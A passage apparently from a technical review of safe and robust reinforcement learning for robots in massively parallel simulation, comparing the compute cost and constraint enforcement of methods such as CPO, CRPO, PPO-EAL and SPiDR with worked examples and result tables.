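### Ten times the work, in two forms

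Sabatini and colleagues trained with 8,192 worlds and rollouts of 24 steps. If one step of one world counts as a simulator call, each update uses $8{,}192 \times 24 = 196{,}608$ calls. A robust method that tries $m$ transition models at every step, including the nominal one, makes $196{,}608\,m$ calls per update, or 1,966,080 for $m = 10$.

An outer search that trains ten policies one after another makes the same number of calls per update of the original run, because it repeats every update ten times. The figures below are calculated rather than measured.

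| Method | Simulator calls | Worlds per batch | Batches in sequence | Policy updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 196,608 | 8,192 | 24 | 1 |
| Ten models at every step | 1,966,080 | 81,920 | 24 | 1 |
| Ten searches in sequence | 1,966,080 | 8,192 | 240 | 10 |

Trying ten models makes each batch larger. The simulator copies the state of each world into nine others, gives each copy different physical parameters, and advances all 81,920 worlds in one call. The searches make the computation longer because their rollouts can't share a batch. The second search can't choose its target until the first has finished.

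Suppose simulation and learning each take one second per update in plain training, for a total of two. Ten searches then take 20 seconds. An update with ten models takes about 11 seconds if the GPU was already fully busy, because simulation takes ten times as long but the policy is updated only once. If the GPU had spare capacity, it may take little more than two seconds.

SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, computes extra next states at each step from simulators with different physical parameters. In a test with plenty of spare computing capacity, training with up to 32 of these extra states per step took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomization.

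That result may not hold for PPO. As and colleagues used SAC by default, and their SAC runs covered 5 million steps in under an hour. Over a full hour, that is about 1,400 steps per second, or about 46,000 simulator calls per second at 33 calls per step. A PPO run of 200 million steps in the same time needs about 56,000 calls per second, even at one call per step. The SAC runs therefore left the simulator mostly idle. With PPO, the extra calls would compete with simulation that already takes much of the GPU's time.

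Once the processor is fully busy, training time depends largely on the total amount of work, and doing that work in parallel helps much less. Lim and Yoo trained navigation policies on a TPU, Google's counterpart to the GPU, starting from about 2,000 worlds and ten-step rollouts. Quadrupling the number of worlds made training take 3.1 times as long with one type of robot and 3.9 times as long with another. Quadrupling the rollout length instead made it take 3.9 and 4.0 times as long, respectively. For the same amount of data, adding worlds rather than lengthening rollouts therefore saved 19% of the time with the first robot but only 2% with the second.

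### Six operations that robust methods need

A robust method can face obstacles besides work and depth. It may need information the simulator doesn't provide, more memory than the GPU has, or a lot of extra code to write and maintain.

| Operation | Example | Main obstacle | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transition probabilities | Table-based RNPG and EPIRC-PGS | Missing simulator access | Fit a separate transition model |
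| Several next states from one state | R3C, RAPO | Total work; memory for stored data or cameras | Advance all copies in one batch |
| A solver call for each state and action | KL sets with a fixed radius | Sequential dependence within each call | A closed form or a fixed number of steps |
| An outer search around training runs | EPIRC-PGS | Sequential dependence between runs | Test several targets at once |
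| An adversary trained in alternation | RCPO | Sequential dependence; engineering effort | Update both from the same rollout |
| Low-noise value estimates | All the methods with proofs | Total work; sequential dependence over long horizons | More worlds and longer rollouts |

A physics simulator computes the next state from equations of motion. Apart from rounding, the same state, action and parameters always give the same next state, so the nominal transition distribution puts all its probability on one outcome. A KL uncertainty set can't add outcomes, so it contains only the nominal distribution, and robust training reduces to ordinary training.

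With a total variation set of radius 0.05, the adversary can move 5% of the probability to any state, such as one in which the robot is suddenly upside down. Finding the worst such state requires searching a continuous space at every step.

Randomizing the physical parameters makes the next state random, but the simulator still returns samples instead of probabilities, however fast the hardware is. An engineer can fit a separate probabilistic model to the samples, as RCPO requires, but that model's errors add to the simulator's.

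Computing several next states is the operation that fits the loop best, since batched simulators already handle many worlds with different parameters. Copying a simulated robot's state takes some care, because the state can include more than positions and velocities. In mjlab, for instance, an optional motor delay holds commands in a buffer, and a copy of the robot without that buffer would carry out the wrong commands.

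Memory is rarely a problem with PPO. If a state consists of 48 four-byte numbers, nine extra next states for each of 196,608 transitions take up about 340 megabytes. For a replay buffer of 10 million transitions, however, they take up about 17 of the 24 gigabytes available on an RTX 4090.

Storing only the worst estimated value would save this space, but stored estimates go out of date as the critic learns. Sabatini and colleagues avoid a similar problem in ordinary SAC by storing the state at which an episode timed out and recomputing its value during training.

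Training can run out of memory much sooner when policies rely on simulated cameras. With its most realistic renderer, Isaac Lab could simulate at most 48 cameras on a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, although its lighter renderers handled several thousand.

Calling a CPU solver for every transition can take much longer than the rest of a training iteration. At 100,000 steps per second, an iteration with 196,608 transitions takes about two seconds. If the solver needs one millisecond per transition and handles them one at a time, it adds 197 seconds, making the iteration about 100 times as long. Using 64 CPU cores cuts the added time to about three seconds, which still more than doubles the iteration time.

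The same inner problem can be fast on a GPU if every transition goes through the same steps. Sorting ten next-state values takes a fixed sequence of comparisons. The best $\alpha$ in the KL formula can be found by halving the search interval 30 times, and all 196,608 searches can run in parallel. A solver that stops when its answer is accurate enough fits less well, because the whole batch has to wait for the slowest transition.

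Ganguly and colleagues found this search too slow, but they ran it only on a desktop CPU. A batched search on a GPU might be fast.

An outer search has to do its training runs in sequence, so ten 15-minute runs take two and a half hours. Starting each run from the previous policy may shorten the later runs, but each still can't start until the one before it finishes.

Extra training runs can reduce the number of sequential rounds. Ten halvings narrow the range of possible targets by a factor of 1,024. Testing three targets at a time narrows the range fourfold per round, so five rounds with 15 runs give the same precision. Testing 31 at a time takes two rounds but 62 runs. Either option saves time only if there are enough GPUs to train all the policies in a round simultaneously.

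An adversary that pushes the robot or changes its friction fits easily into massively parallel simulation because it only supplies another input to the simulator. An adversary that chooses the next state, like the one Bossens trained, replaces the simulator and again needs transition probabilities.

Adversary updates can also lengthen each training iteration. If the adversary makes five updates for each policy update, each from a fresh rollout, the iteration contains six rollouts in sequence instead of one. Training both networks on the same rollout avoids this delay but gives the adversary less chance to adapt to the latest policy. A constrained problem needs separate adversaries for reward and cost. They can run in parallel, but each gets only half the data unless the number of worlds doubles.

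**Low-noise estimates.** Averaging over many worlds parallelizes very well, but noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of worlds, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many. Comparing models makes this harder because they share the worlds. If ten models split 8,192 worlds evenly, each gets about 819, and each model's estimate is about 3.2 times as noisy as with all 8,192.

Choosing the worst model from noisy estimates also introduces a bias. Suppose ten models have the same true cost and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then about 1.5 too high on average, which makes the policy more cautious than the uncertainty set requires.

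Simulating more worlds in parallel also doesn't shorten a long horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost about 460 steps ahead still has 1% of the weight of an immediate cost, and reaching it takes about 20 consecutive rollouts of 24 steps. A critic can predict the costs beyond the end of a rollout instead, but its predictions lag behind each change in the policy. The proofs assume that evaluation is accurate at every policy update, which could require many sequential critic updates.

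### How engineers choose an algorithm

The best-documented reason for choosing an algorithm is training time. Seo and colleagues describe robot development as a cycle in which engineers train a policy, try it on hardware, find mismatches, correct the simulator and train again. An algorithm that takes ten times as long to train therefore lengthens every cycle. *FastDSAC* describes short training times and rapid iteration as primary goals of the field, and *FlashSAC* (2026) compares algorithms by compute time as well as by the number of environment steps.

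In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 (which learns a model of the system and plans with it) on 18 simulated control tasks to test whether their ranking depends on the measure used. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer interactions, but PPO often reached a competitive policy in less time.

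PPO benefited from parallel environments, while SAC and TD-MPC2 ran in their usual forms, which don't exploit massive parallelism. This may explain why Seo and colleagues found the opposite for their tuned off-policy algorithms. Hamed and colleagues also found that domain randomization didn't consistently favor any of the three algorithms, so engineers who choose PPO for its speed don't appear to lose robustness.

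Another documented reason is compatibility with existing code, which As and colleagues emphasize. They had an interest in making this point because they were proposing a simpler alternative, but the operations described above support it. All these accounts come from researchers describing their own field, not from surveys of robotics engineers.

Other explanations are plausible but lack direct evidence. For example, tuning repeats any slowdown in every trial run. Twenty 15-minute runs take five hours, but with a method that is ten times slower they take more than two days. Engineers may also distrust policies that give up performance to guard against unlikely physical conditions, or their projects may have no numerical cost budget.

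Simulation software may discourage constrained methods. Isaac Lab's step function returns observations, rewards, two kinds of episode-ending signal and a general container for other data, but it has no separate output for a safety cost. mjlab's walking task penalizes joint-limit violations in the reward. An engineer who follows these examples has to decide how heavily to penalize each violation, a difficulty that a cost budget is meant to avoid.

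## Why are safety constraints hard to enforce in parallel training even without robustness?

A cost budget is hard to enforce in massively parallel training even if the simulator is perfect. The standard algorithms for constrained problems compare the budget with the current policy's cost over a whole episode. A short parallel rollout covers only part of an episode, so it doesn't give that cost directly.

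### How three standard algorithms enforce a budget

PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CRPO all add a cost critic to ordinary training. The critic's predictions of future cost help estimate the cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$, the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following the current policy there. The reward advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the same quantity for reward.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) uses PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline for Safety Gym. This method runs PPO on the combined advantage $A_r - \lambda A_c$, but the multiplier $\lambda$ adjusts slowly. For example, if $\lambda$ is 2, its step size is 0.1 and the cost stays 1 below the budget, $\lambda$ takes 20 updates to reach zero. Until then, training still trades away reward to lower a cost that is already within budget. When $\lambda$ is too low, the same slow adjustment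 lets the policy stay over budget.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, built the budget into the policy update itself. At each update, CPO looks for a new policy $\pi$ near the current policy $\pi_k$ by solving

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[A_r(s,a)\bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \qquad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

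The states in these averages come from the current policy and the actions from the new one. The last condition is the trust region, which limits the average KL distance between the two policies.

CPO solves an approximate version of this problem. It treats reward and cost as linear in the policy's parameters and the KL distance as quadratic, as described in *TRC* (2023), a paper on a related method. Finding the step then takes a series of conjugate-gradient iterations, each of which needs the previous result. Lim and Yoo used 15 iterations in their tests. If the step breaks a limit when checked on the batch, a line search shortens it.

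Sometimes no step within the trust region meets the budget. The later trust-region method in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) handles this case with a recovery step that only reduces cost. It also uses a line search after every step, because approximation errors can make even a recovery step violate the constraint.

Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact CPO update exceeds the budget by at most

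$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. Even if $\epsilon$ is only 0.01, the policy could be 14 over budget, and the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 when each step costs at most 1. The bound also assumes that the algorithm knows $C(\pi_k)$, the current policy's cost.

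*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) removes the Lagrange multiplier and instead switches between steps that improve reward and steps that reduce cost. It therefore responds to each cost check immediately, whereas a multiplier has to rise or fall first. The robust method RRPO is based on CRPO.

Xu and colleagues prove that CRPO's constraint violation shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates. The multiplier method they compare it with has a bound proportional to $1/T^{1/4}$ when neural networks or other approximations replace a table. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many updates with CRPO and 10,000 times as many with the multiplier method. However, CRPO's guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those that passed the cost check during training, and the final policy may be worse.

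| Algorithm | Added to each update | What the episode cost determines |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Cost critic, one multiplier step | Whether the penalty rises or falls |
| CPO | Cost critic, second-order step, line search | How much cost the update may add |
| CRPO | Cost critic, one comparison | Whether to improve reward or reduce cost |

None of these additions is a serious obstacle on a GPU. The conjugate-gradient iterations make an update take longer, but their number can be fixed in advance. The bigger problem is shown in the last column of the table.

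### A thousand-step budget and ten-step rollouts

Lim and Yoo studied this problem in Point Goal, a Safety Gym task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals among eight hazards. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps. Every step inside a hazard adds 1 to the episode's cost, which is limited to 25.

With ten-step rollouts, each update covers only 1% of a 1,000-step episode. If all environments start together, they also finish together, once every 100 updates. A training run of 500 updates therefore provides complete episode costs only five times.

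One workaround is to reuse the latest completed cost measurement until a new one arrives. If that cost was 10 over budget and the multiplier's step size is 0.01, the multiplier rises by 0.1 at every update. After 100 updates without a new measurement, it has risen by 10, even if the policy became safe after the first few updates.

The new measurement is itself out of date because it combines the costs of 100 successive policies, each of which controlled the robot for ten steps. Each policy also starts where the previous one left the robot, so a cautious policy may start inside a hazard that an earlier policy drove into. The cost of its own ten steps is then partly due to that earlier policy.

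Starting all environments together also makes the task harder to learn. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025), in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that the first batch then contains only the first few steps of an episode, the second batch only the next few, and so on. By the time the early steps appear again, the networks may have forgotten what they learned about them. In a simple test task, PPO did worse as episodes grew longer relative to the rollouts.

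### Assembling an episode from different environments

Bharthulwar and colleagues solve this with staggered resets, which start the environments at different points in the episode. Some simulation code already did something similar, but they say the accompanying publications usually didn't describe it.

For Point Goal, 2,000 environments can form 100 groups of 20. Before training, the first group stays at step 0, the second advances to step 10, the third to step 20, and so on up to step 990. These steps can use random actions or the untrained policy. Together, the groups then cover the whole episode in every ten-step rollout, and one group finishes and resets after each update.

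Lim and Yoo use this arrangement to estimate the cost of a full episode. They average the ten-step costs within each group and add up the averages:

$$\hat{C} = \sum_{m=0}^{99} \bar{c}_m,$$

where $\bar{c}_m$ is the average cost in group $m$. If the groups average 0.3 each, the estimated episode cost is 30, which is 5 over budget. All the actions behind the estimate come from the current policy, and a new estimate is available at every update.

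As an alternative, they averaged the cost critic's predictions over the states in the batch, but this controlled cost less reliably because the critic's errors affect the estimate.

### A margin for noise and a correction for old states

The estimate is noisy because each part of the episode has only 20 environments. Lim and Yoo therefore add a finite-sample margin to the estimated cost before comparing it with the budget. To calculate it, they first scale each environment's ten-step cost up to a full episode by multiplying it by 100. The average of these scaled costs is $\hat{C}$, and the margin is

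$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\alpha)}{E}} + \frac{7R\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(E-1)}.$$

Here $E$ is the number of environments, $S^2$ is the variance of the scaled costs, $R$ is their largest possible value and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error, which Lim and Yoo set to 5%. A robot that spends all ten steps in a hazard has a scaled cost of 1,000, so $R = 1{,}000$.

If the standard deviation $S$ is 100, the margin is about 10.4 with 2,000 environments, so the policy must keep its estimated cost below 14.6 to satisfy a budget of 25. With 8,000 environments, the margin falls to about 4.1 and the limit on estimated cost rises to 20.9. Parallel simulation can therefore make a constraint less restrictive, because more data reduces the allowance for noise.

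A second adjustment, PIS-DICE, corrects for starting states that earlier policies reached. It weights each state by an estimate of how often the current policy would have reached it, relative to how often it appears in the batch. If the current policy would have reached a state near a hazard half as often as it appears in the batch, the correct weight is 0.5.

Nobody can compute these weights directly, so Lim and Yoo train two small networks. One outputs weights for the states at the start of a rollout. The other is trained to detect inconsistencies between the weighted starting states and the states that the robots reach ten steps later, and the first is trained to reduce them. If the weights indicate that the estimated cost is too low, the algorithm tightens the budget further. It never relaxes the budget, even when the weights indicate that the estimated cost is too high.

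Lim and Yoo prove that a policy whose adjusted cost stays within the budget is safe with at least 95% probability. The proof assumes that the second adjustment fully covers the effect of the old states, but learned weights can't guarantee this. The result applies to the policy that collected the data, not to the new policy that the update produces. Even if the assumption holds, the 5% chance of error applies to each update separately, so on average as many as 25 of 500 updates could rely on a wrong safety check.

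### What happened in the tests

The table shows CPO's results on Point Goal, averaged over the last ten updates of eight training runs. The staggered runs use the cost estimate assembled from all groups, and the tightened runs apply both the margin and the PIS-DICE correction.

| Resets and budget | Environments | Reward | Cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, latest finished episode | 2,000 | 15.1 | 55.5 |
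| Staggered, not tightened | 2,000 | 14.6 | 27.1 |
| Staggered, tightened | 2,000 | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| Staggered, not tightened | 8,000 | 21.2 | 27.0 |
| Staggered, tightened | 8,000 | 18.8 | 21.2 |
| Staggered, tightened | 32,000 | 23.4 | 23.1 |

Staggered resets with the new estimate cut the cost by half and left the reward almost unchanged. This comparison changes both the mixture of data in each batch and the cost estimate, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Without a margin, the policies still ended slightly over budget.

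Tightening the budget brought the cost below the limit, but with 2,000 environments it also nearly halved the reward. The reward fell much less with 8,000 environments. A car-like robot showed the same pattern, with a cost of 65.9 under synchronous resets and 21.1 with staggered resets, a tighter budget and 8,000 environments.

Most of the safety gain from tightening came from the finite-sample margin. With 2,000 environments, the margin alone lowered the cost from 27.1 to 17.4, while the PIS-DICE correction alone lowered it only to 25.8. With 8,000 environments, the correction alone made no difference. Its extra networks seem hard to justify for the tasks tested, though Lim and Yoo suggest that the correction may matter more in tasks where old and new policies lead to very different states.

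More environments were also more useful than longer rollouts. With 80,000 steps per batch and a tightened budget, 8,000 environments with ten-step rollouts earned a reward of 18.8, compared with 16.4 for 2,000 environments with 40-step rollouts. The second term of the margin depends on the number of environments, so longer rollouts don't reduce it.

Massively parallel training was less sample-efficient than conventional training with a few environments and full episodes, generally earning less reward for the same number of steps. But it collected steps much faster, and with 8,000 environments it reached a similar reward with better constraint satisfaction in substantially less time. On a walking task with a simulated four-legged robot, CRPO with 8,000 environments earned more reward than the conventional version and finished much sooner.

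Lim and Yoo warn that separate margins for many constraints could make training too conservative. Their Goal tasks have only one constraint, but a walking robot may need limits on the position, speed and torque of its joints.

### PPO-EAL and limits on the share of unsafe steps

*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for finished episodes by setting a budget for the share of steps in the batch that break a physical limit. Any rollout provides an estimate of this share. A budget of 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode corresponds to a share of 2.5% if the batch represents all parts of the episode equally. It may not do so when resets are synchronous and rollouts are short.

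PPO-EAL changes the multiplier method by adding a squared penalty. Its theoretical objective for one constraint is

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(C(\pi)-d\bigr) - \frac{\rho}{2}\,\max\bigl(0,\,C(\pi)-d\bigr)^2,$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the new term. This form is known as an augmented Lagrangian. If the cost is 3 over budget, the multiplier is 0.5 and $\rho = 1$, the pressure to reduce cost is $0.5 + 3 = 3.5$ per unit. It falls back to 0.5 as soon as the policy meets the budget, so the method can respond before the multiplier has moved.

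A variant, PPO-EAL-m, also takes into account whether the cost is rising or falling:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C-d) + k\,(C-C_{\text{previous}})\bigr).$$

The last term raises the multiplier faster while the cost is increasing and lowers it sooner once the cost starts to fall, which damps oscillations.

Ding and colleagues prove that a finite $\rho$ is enough to make the penalized problem agree locally with the constrained one, if the multiplier is close to its best value. But their training formula squares an average of normalized cost advantages instead of the excess over the budget. This average is zero at the start of each update, however unsafe the current policy is, so the proof doesn't directly cover the published algorithm. In practice they use a small $\rho$ and describe the squared term as a mild stabilizer. Values 50 or 100 times larger led to violations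 of the cost limit.

The experiments compared PPO-EAL in Isaac Lab with ordinary PPO and three constrained versions: PPO-Lagrangian, P3O (which penalizes violations directly) and PPO-AL (an earlier augmented Lagrangian method). The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, balancing two linked poles, reaching with a robot arm and walking with the four-legged ANYmal-C robot. The table shows the share of steps in which each limit was violated in the walking task, averaged over the last 100 training iterations.

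| Method | Joint position | Joint velocity | Joint torque | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed share | 1% | 0.1% | 0.005% | |
| PPO | 8.3% | 0.40% | 0.014% | 27.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.78% | 0.076% | 0.0043% | 27.1 |
| P3O | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.0013% | 25.7 |
| PPO-AL | 0.71% | 0.13% | 0.011% | 26.9 |
| PPO-EAL | 0.72% | 0.094% | 0.0042% | 27.5 |
| PPO-EAL-m | 0.84% | 0.081% | 0.0036% | 27.6 |

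PPO-EAL-m met all three limits and earned the highest reward, but PPO-Lagrangian also met them and earned only about 2% less. The difference was much larger in the reaching task, where PPO-EAL-m scored 33.7 and PPO-Lagrangian scored 18.7. Ordinary PPO, which had no constraint to satisfy, scored only 18.5, so both low scores may reflect trouble learning the task itself.

The walking results also depend on the random seed, which determines the starting network and other chance events in training. The table uses the default seed. Across five seeds, PPO-EAL clearly met all the limits on one and PPO-EAL-m on two, and each had one borderline result. Ding and colleagues didn't repeat this test for the other methods, so it's unclear whether PPO-EAL is more reliable than PPO-Lagrangian.

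A further test of PPO-EAL used a real robot arm, which had to fit a gear onto a shaft. Training allowed the contact force to exceed 15 newtons in at most 0.2% of steps. It also varied the controller's settings and added noise to the position readings. Without further training on the real arm, PPO-EAL succeeded in 80% of 20 trials and ordinary PPO in 30%. When the shaft was outside the area used in training, PPO-EAL still succeeded about 80% of the time, while PPO always failed.

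Contact was also gentler, with peak force in successful trials averaging 53.4 newtons with PPO, 28.7 with PPO-EAL and 21.5 with PPO-EAL-m. All three averages are above 15 newtons, but brief peaks can fit within the 0.2% of steps that the constraint allows. Ding and colleagues reported only peak forces on the real arm, not the share of unsafe steps, so these results don't show whether the policies met the constraint. The test is good evidence for including a force constraint in training. It is weaker evidence for the augmented Lagrangian, since the hardware comparison didn't include PPO-Lagrangian.

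### Fixed penalties and early endings

Many engineers can avoid this complexity by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. This is equivalent to PPO-Lagrangian with a constant multiplier. It needs no separate cost critic and no episode cost, so it fits any parallel pipeline.

A fixed penalty can't guarantee a particular level of cost. To meet a cost limit of 25, the engineer has to train a policy, measure its cost, adjust the penalty and train again. Changing another part of the reward can make the penalty too weak or too strong. Ding and colleagues note that penalties large enough to enforce a constraint can also make training unstable.

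Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, found no systematic procedure for choosing the weights in a reward function. They trained a six-legged robot with wheels to stand up, and none of five hand-designed reward functions produced the target pose. Training succeeded when they used only constraints and adjusted the constraints' multipliers automatically. On the real robot, the resulting policy worked from all 19 starting poses tested. They don't claim that every hand-designed reward would fail.

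Ending an episode at the first violation is another simple substitute. The robot loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards, which acts as a penalty. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, ending early can lose almost 100 in discounted reward, but the loss is very small near the end of a fixed-length episode. If the remaining rewards are mostly negative, ending early improves the total, so the policy may even learn to break the rule.

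Ending episodes early also provides no way to specify an acceptable cost. In tests by Ishihara and colleagues, both PPO-Lagrangian and a method that turns constraints into early endings failed to learn the standing-up task, where important constraints apply only at the last step. But these tests used a single simulated robot, so they don't show how either method would perform with thousands.

### Precise estimates from a wrong simulator

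None of these results guarantees safety when the simulator is wrong. Lim and Yoo trained and tested in simulation, and their margin covers only sampling noise. If the simulated floor has too much grip, all 32,000 environments share the same error, and adding more environments only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong cost. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that results on a real robot depend heavily on the simulator's accuracy.

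More parallel simulation can leave less room for such errors. In the Point Goal tests, where the cost budget was 25, tightened training gave a cost of 13.9 with 2,000 environments and 23.1 with 32,000. If the real cost were 20% higher than the simulated one, the first policy would stay within the budget at 16.7, but the second would exceed it at 27.7.

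## Can domain randomization be made safe at little extra cost?

Domain randomization limits only the average safety cost across its simulators, and the real system may be worse than that average or unlike any of them. Running more simulations can't correct an error that all the simulators share, so the safety constraint has to allow for simulator error.

In the three-state example, a modest error is enough to cause a violation. Suppose every simulator gives $a_1$ a 60% chance of reaching the costly state $s_1$ and $a_2$ a 50% chance, while the real chances are 70% and 60%. Domain randomization chooses $a_1$, which just meets the budget of 5.4 in simulation but has a real cost of 6.3. Only $a_2$ is safe, with a real cost of 5.4. A different distribution over the simulators wouldn't help, because they are all identical.

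As and colleagues designed the example to show that domain randomization can fail no matter how close the simulators are to reality. But the overrun shrinks with the error. If each probability is wrong by 0.001 instead of 0.1, the same construction puts the policy over budget by only 0.009.

Randomizing over wider ranges does not necessarily make domain randomization safe. In a simulated race car experiment, As and colleagues widened the range of a throttle parameter that controls how fast the car can drive from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but domain randomization still exceeded the safety budget in testing. One likely reason is that a wider range also adds slow cars, whose low safety cost offsets that of the fast ones in the average.

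### A bound on the real cost

SPiDR, short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization", keeps the parallel simulators but adds a penalty to the cost of steps where they may be wrong. The size of the penalty comes from a bound on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one.

The bound comes from considering a run that starts in the simulator and switches to the real system after some number of steps. Delaying the switch by one step replaces one real transition with a simulated one. This changes the expected cost only if the two transitions lead to states with different future costs. The difference in expected cost between a fully simulated run and a fully real one is the sum of these changes.

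Each change depends on how wrong the simulator is and how much the error matters. The Wasserstein distance $W_\xi(s,a)$ measures how wrong simulator $\xi$ is about the next state. It is the smallest total of probability times distance moved that turns the simulated distribution into the real one. The Lipschitz constant $L$ measures how much errors matter, as the most that the real future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. Multiplying the two and adding up over the states that the policy visits gives

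$$C_{P^\star}(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\Bigl[\,C_{P_\xi}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi_\xi}\bigl[W_\xi(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr],$$

where $d^\pi_\xi$ is the policy's visitation distribution in simulator $\xi$.

In the three-state example, the states $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Correcting the simulator's probabilities for $a_1$ means moving 0.1 of probability over a distance of 1, so $W = 0.1$ in $s_0$. The same holds for $a_2$, and the simulator is exact in the other two states. The future cost is 10 from $s_1$ and 0 from $s_2$, so $L = 10$.

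The system spends only its first step in $s_0$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that step has a visitation share of $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. The bound therefore adds

$$\frac{0.9 \times 10}{0.1} \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.9$$

to each simulated cost, giving 6.3 for $a_1$ and 5.4 for $a_2$. Here the bound equals the real cost, but in most problems it would be looser.

### The penalty and a superfluous factor

SPiDR turns the bound into a penalty on individual steps, so that an ordinary constrained solver can use it. A policy's total discounted cost is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its average cost under the visitation distribution. The bound already contains that factor, so the penalty for a single step has to leave it out:

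$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma L \,\max_\xi W_\xi(s,a).$$

The maximum covers the least accurate simulator. In the example, the penalty is $0.9 \times 10 \times 0.1 = 0.9$ in $s_0$ and zero elsewhere.

However, As and colleagues keep the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in their published penalty formula and in their conference slides. The total then includes the factor twice. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty in $s_0$ becomes 9 instead of 0.9.

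| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cost | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Real cost | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Simulated cost plus a penalty of 0.9 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Simulated cost plus a penalty of 9 | 14.4 | 13.5 |

With the smaller penalty, only $a_2$ meets the budget of 5.4, so training chooses the safe action, but with the larger penalty, no policy meets it. The paper states its example only in symbols, so these figures and the check of the formula do not come from the paper.

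The extra factor doesn't invalidate the safety theorem, because too large a penalty is still conservative. It also matters little in practice, because SPiDR's users tune the size of the penalty anyway.

According to the theorem, if a policy's average penalized cost is within the budget, its real cost is too. This holds even if the policy doesn't earn the highest reward, so the safety proof doesn't depend on strong duality or on a solver that finds the optimum. In effect, SPiDR protects against every real system within a certain distance of the simulators, without searching for the worst one. Because it is pessimistic only about cost and averages the reward, it also avoids the conflict between two worst models.

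In exchange, SPiDR offers no guarantee that the policy is close to the best safe one. The theoretical penalty can be far too large, especially for robots that can fall. Suppose a 1 cm change in foot position can make a robot fall, after which it incurs a cost of 1 per step forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted future cost changes by up to 100 over that centimetre, so $L$ is about 10,000 per metre. A simulator error of 1 mm then adds a penalty of 9.9 to every step, although the real cost of a step is never more than 1.

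### Disagreement as a stand-in for error

Nobody can calculate this penalty before deployment, because both $L$ and $W$ depend on the real system. SPiDR replaces it with a measure of how much the simulators disagree. For the current state and action, it computes a next state in each of $n$ randomly chosen simulators, takes the variance of each coordinate, and adds the variances up:

$$v(s,a) = \sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}\bigl(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\bigr).$$

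Here $s'_{i,j}$ is coordinate $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$. The penalized cost is $c + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is a weight the designer chooses, not the multiplier of earlier sections.

Suppose four simulators predict that a car's next speed will be 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, and agree on everything else. The variance of these predictions is 0.02. Multiplying it by a weight of 45, which worked on a real race car, gives a penalty of 0.9. If all four had predicted 1.0, there would be no penalty.

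A training iteration then runs as follows:

1. Before training, draw one set of physical parameters for each parallel world, plus $n$ further sets for each world.
2. In every world, let the policy choose an action in the current state.
3. Compute the next state, the reward and the cost with the world's own parameters.
4. From the same state and with the same action, compute a next state for each of the $n$ further sets.
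5. Calculate $v$ from those $n$ states and add $\lambda v$ to the cost.
6. Store the state, action, reward and penalized cost, then continue from the world's own next state.
7. When the rollout ends, pass the data to any constrained solver to update the policy.

The method adds only steps 4 and 5 and the extra draws in step 1 to domain randomization. The solver can be a multiplier method or one that switches between reward and cost, like CRPO, and it handles the penalized cost like any other cost.

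R3C also computes several next states from one state, but it then needs a critic to rank them. SPiDR stores one number for each transition instead of $n$ next states, which avoids most of the extra memory in a replay buffer. That number depends only on the simulators, so it doesn't go out of date as the critic learns. Each simulated world also keeps its own parameters for whole rollouts, so the policy trains on the long-term effects of different physics, which R3C's single altered steps can't capture.

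Still, SPiDR compares simulators over only one step, since it discards the extra next states immediately. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Ren, Wang and colleagues instead carry a set of randomized versions of the simulation forward together from step to step, to train a robot hand to catch objects. Their method aims at robust performance and doesn't enforce a safety budget.

The variance also does not measure harm. If the simulators disagree about how far a robot will slide, the penalty is the same in an empty hall as beside a staircase. As and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may avoid rewarding places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

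### What the proof covers and what it leaves to tuning

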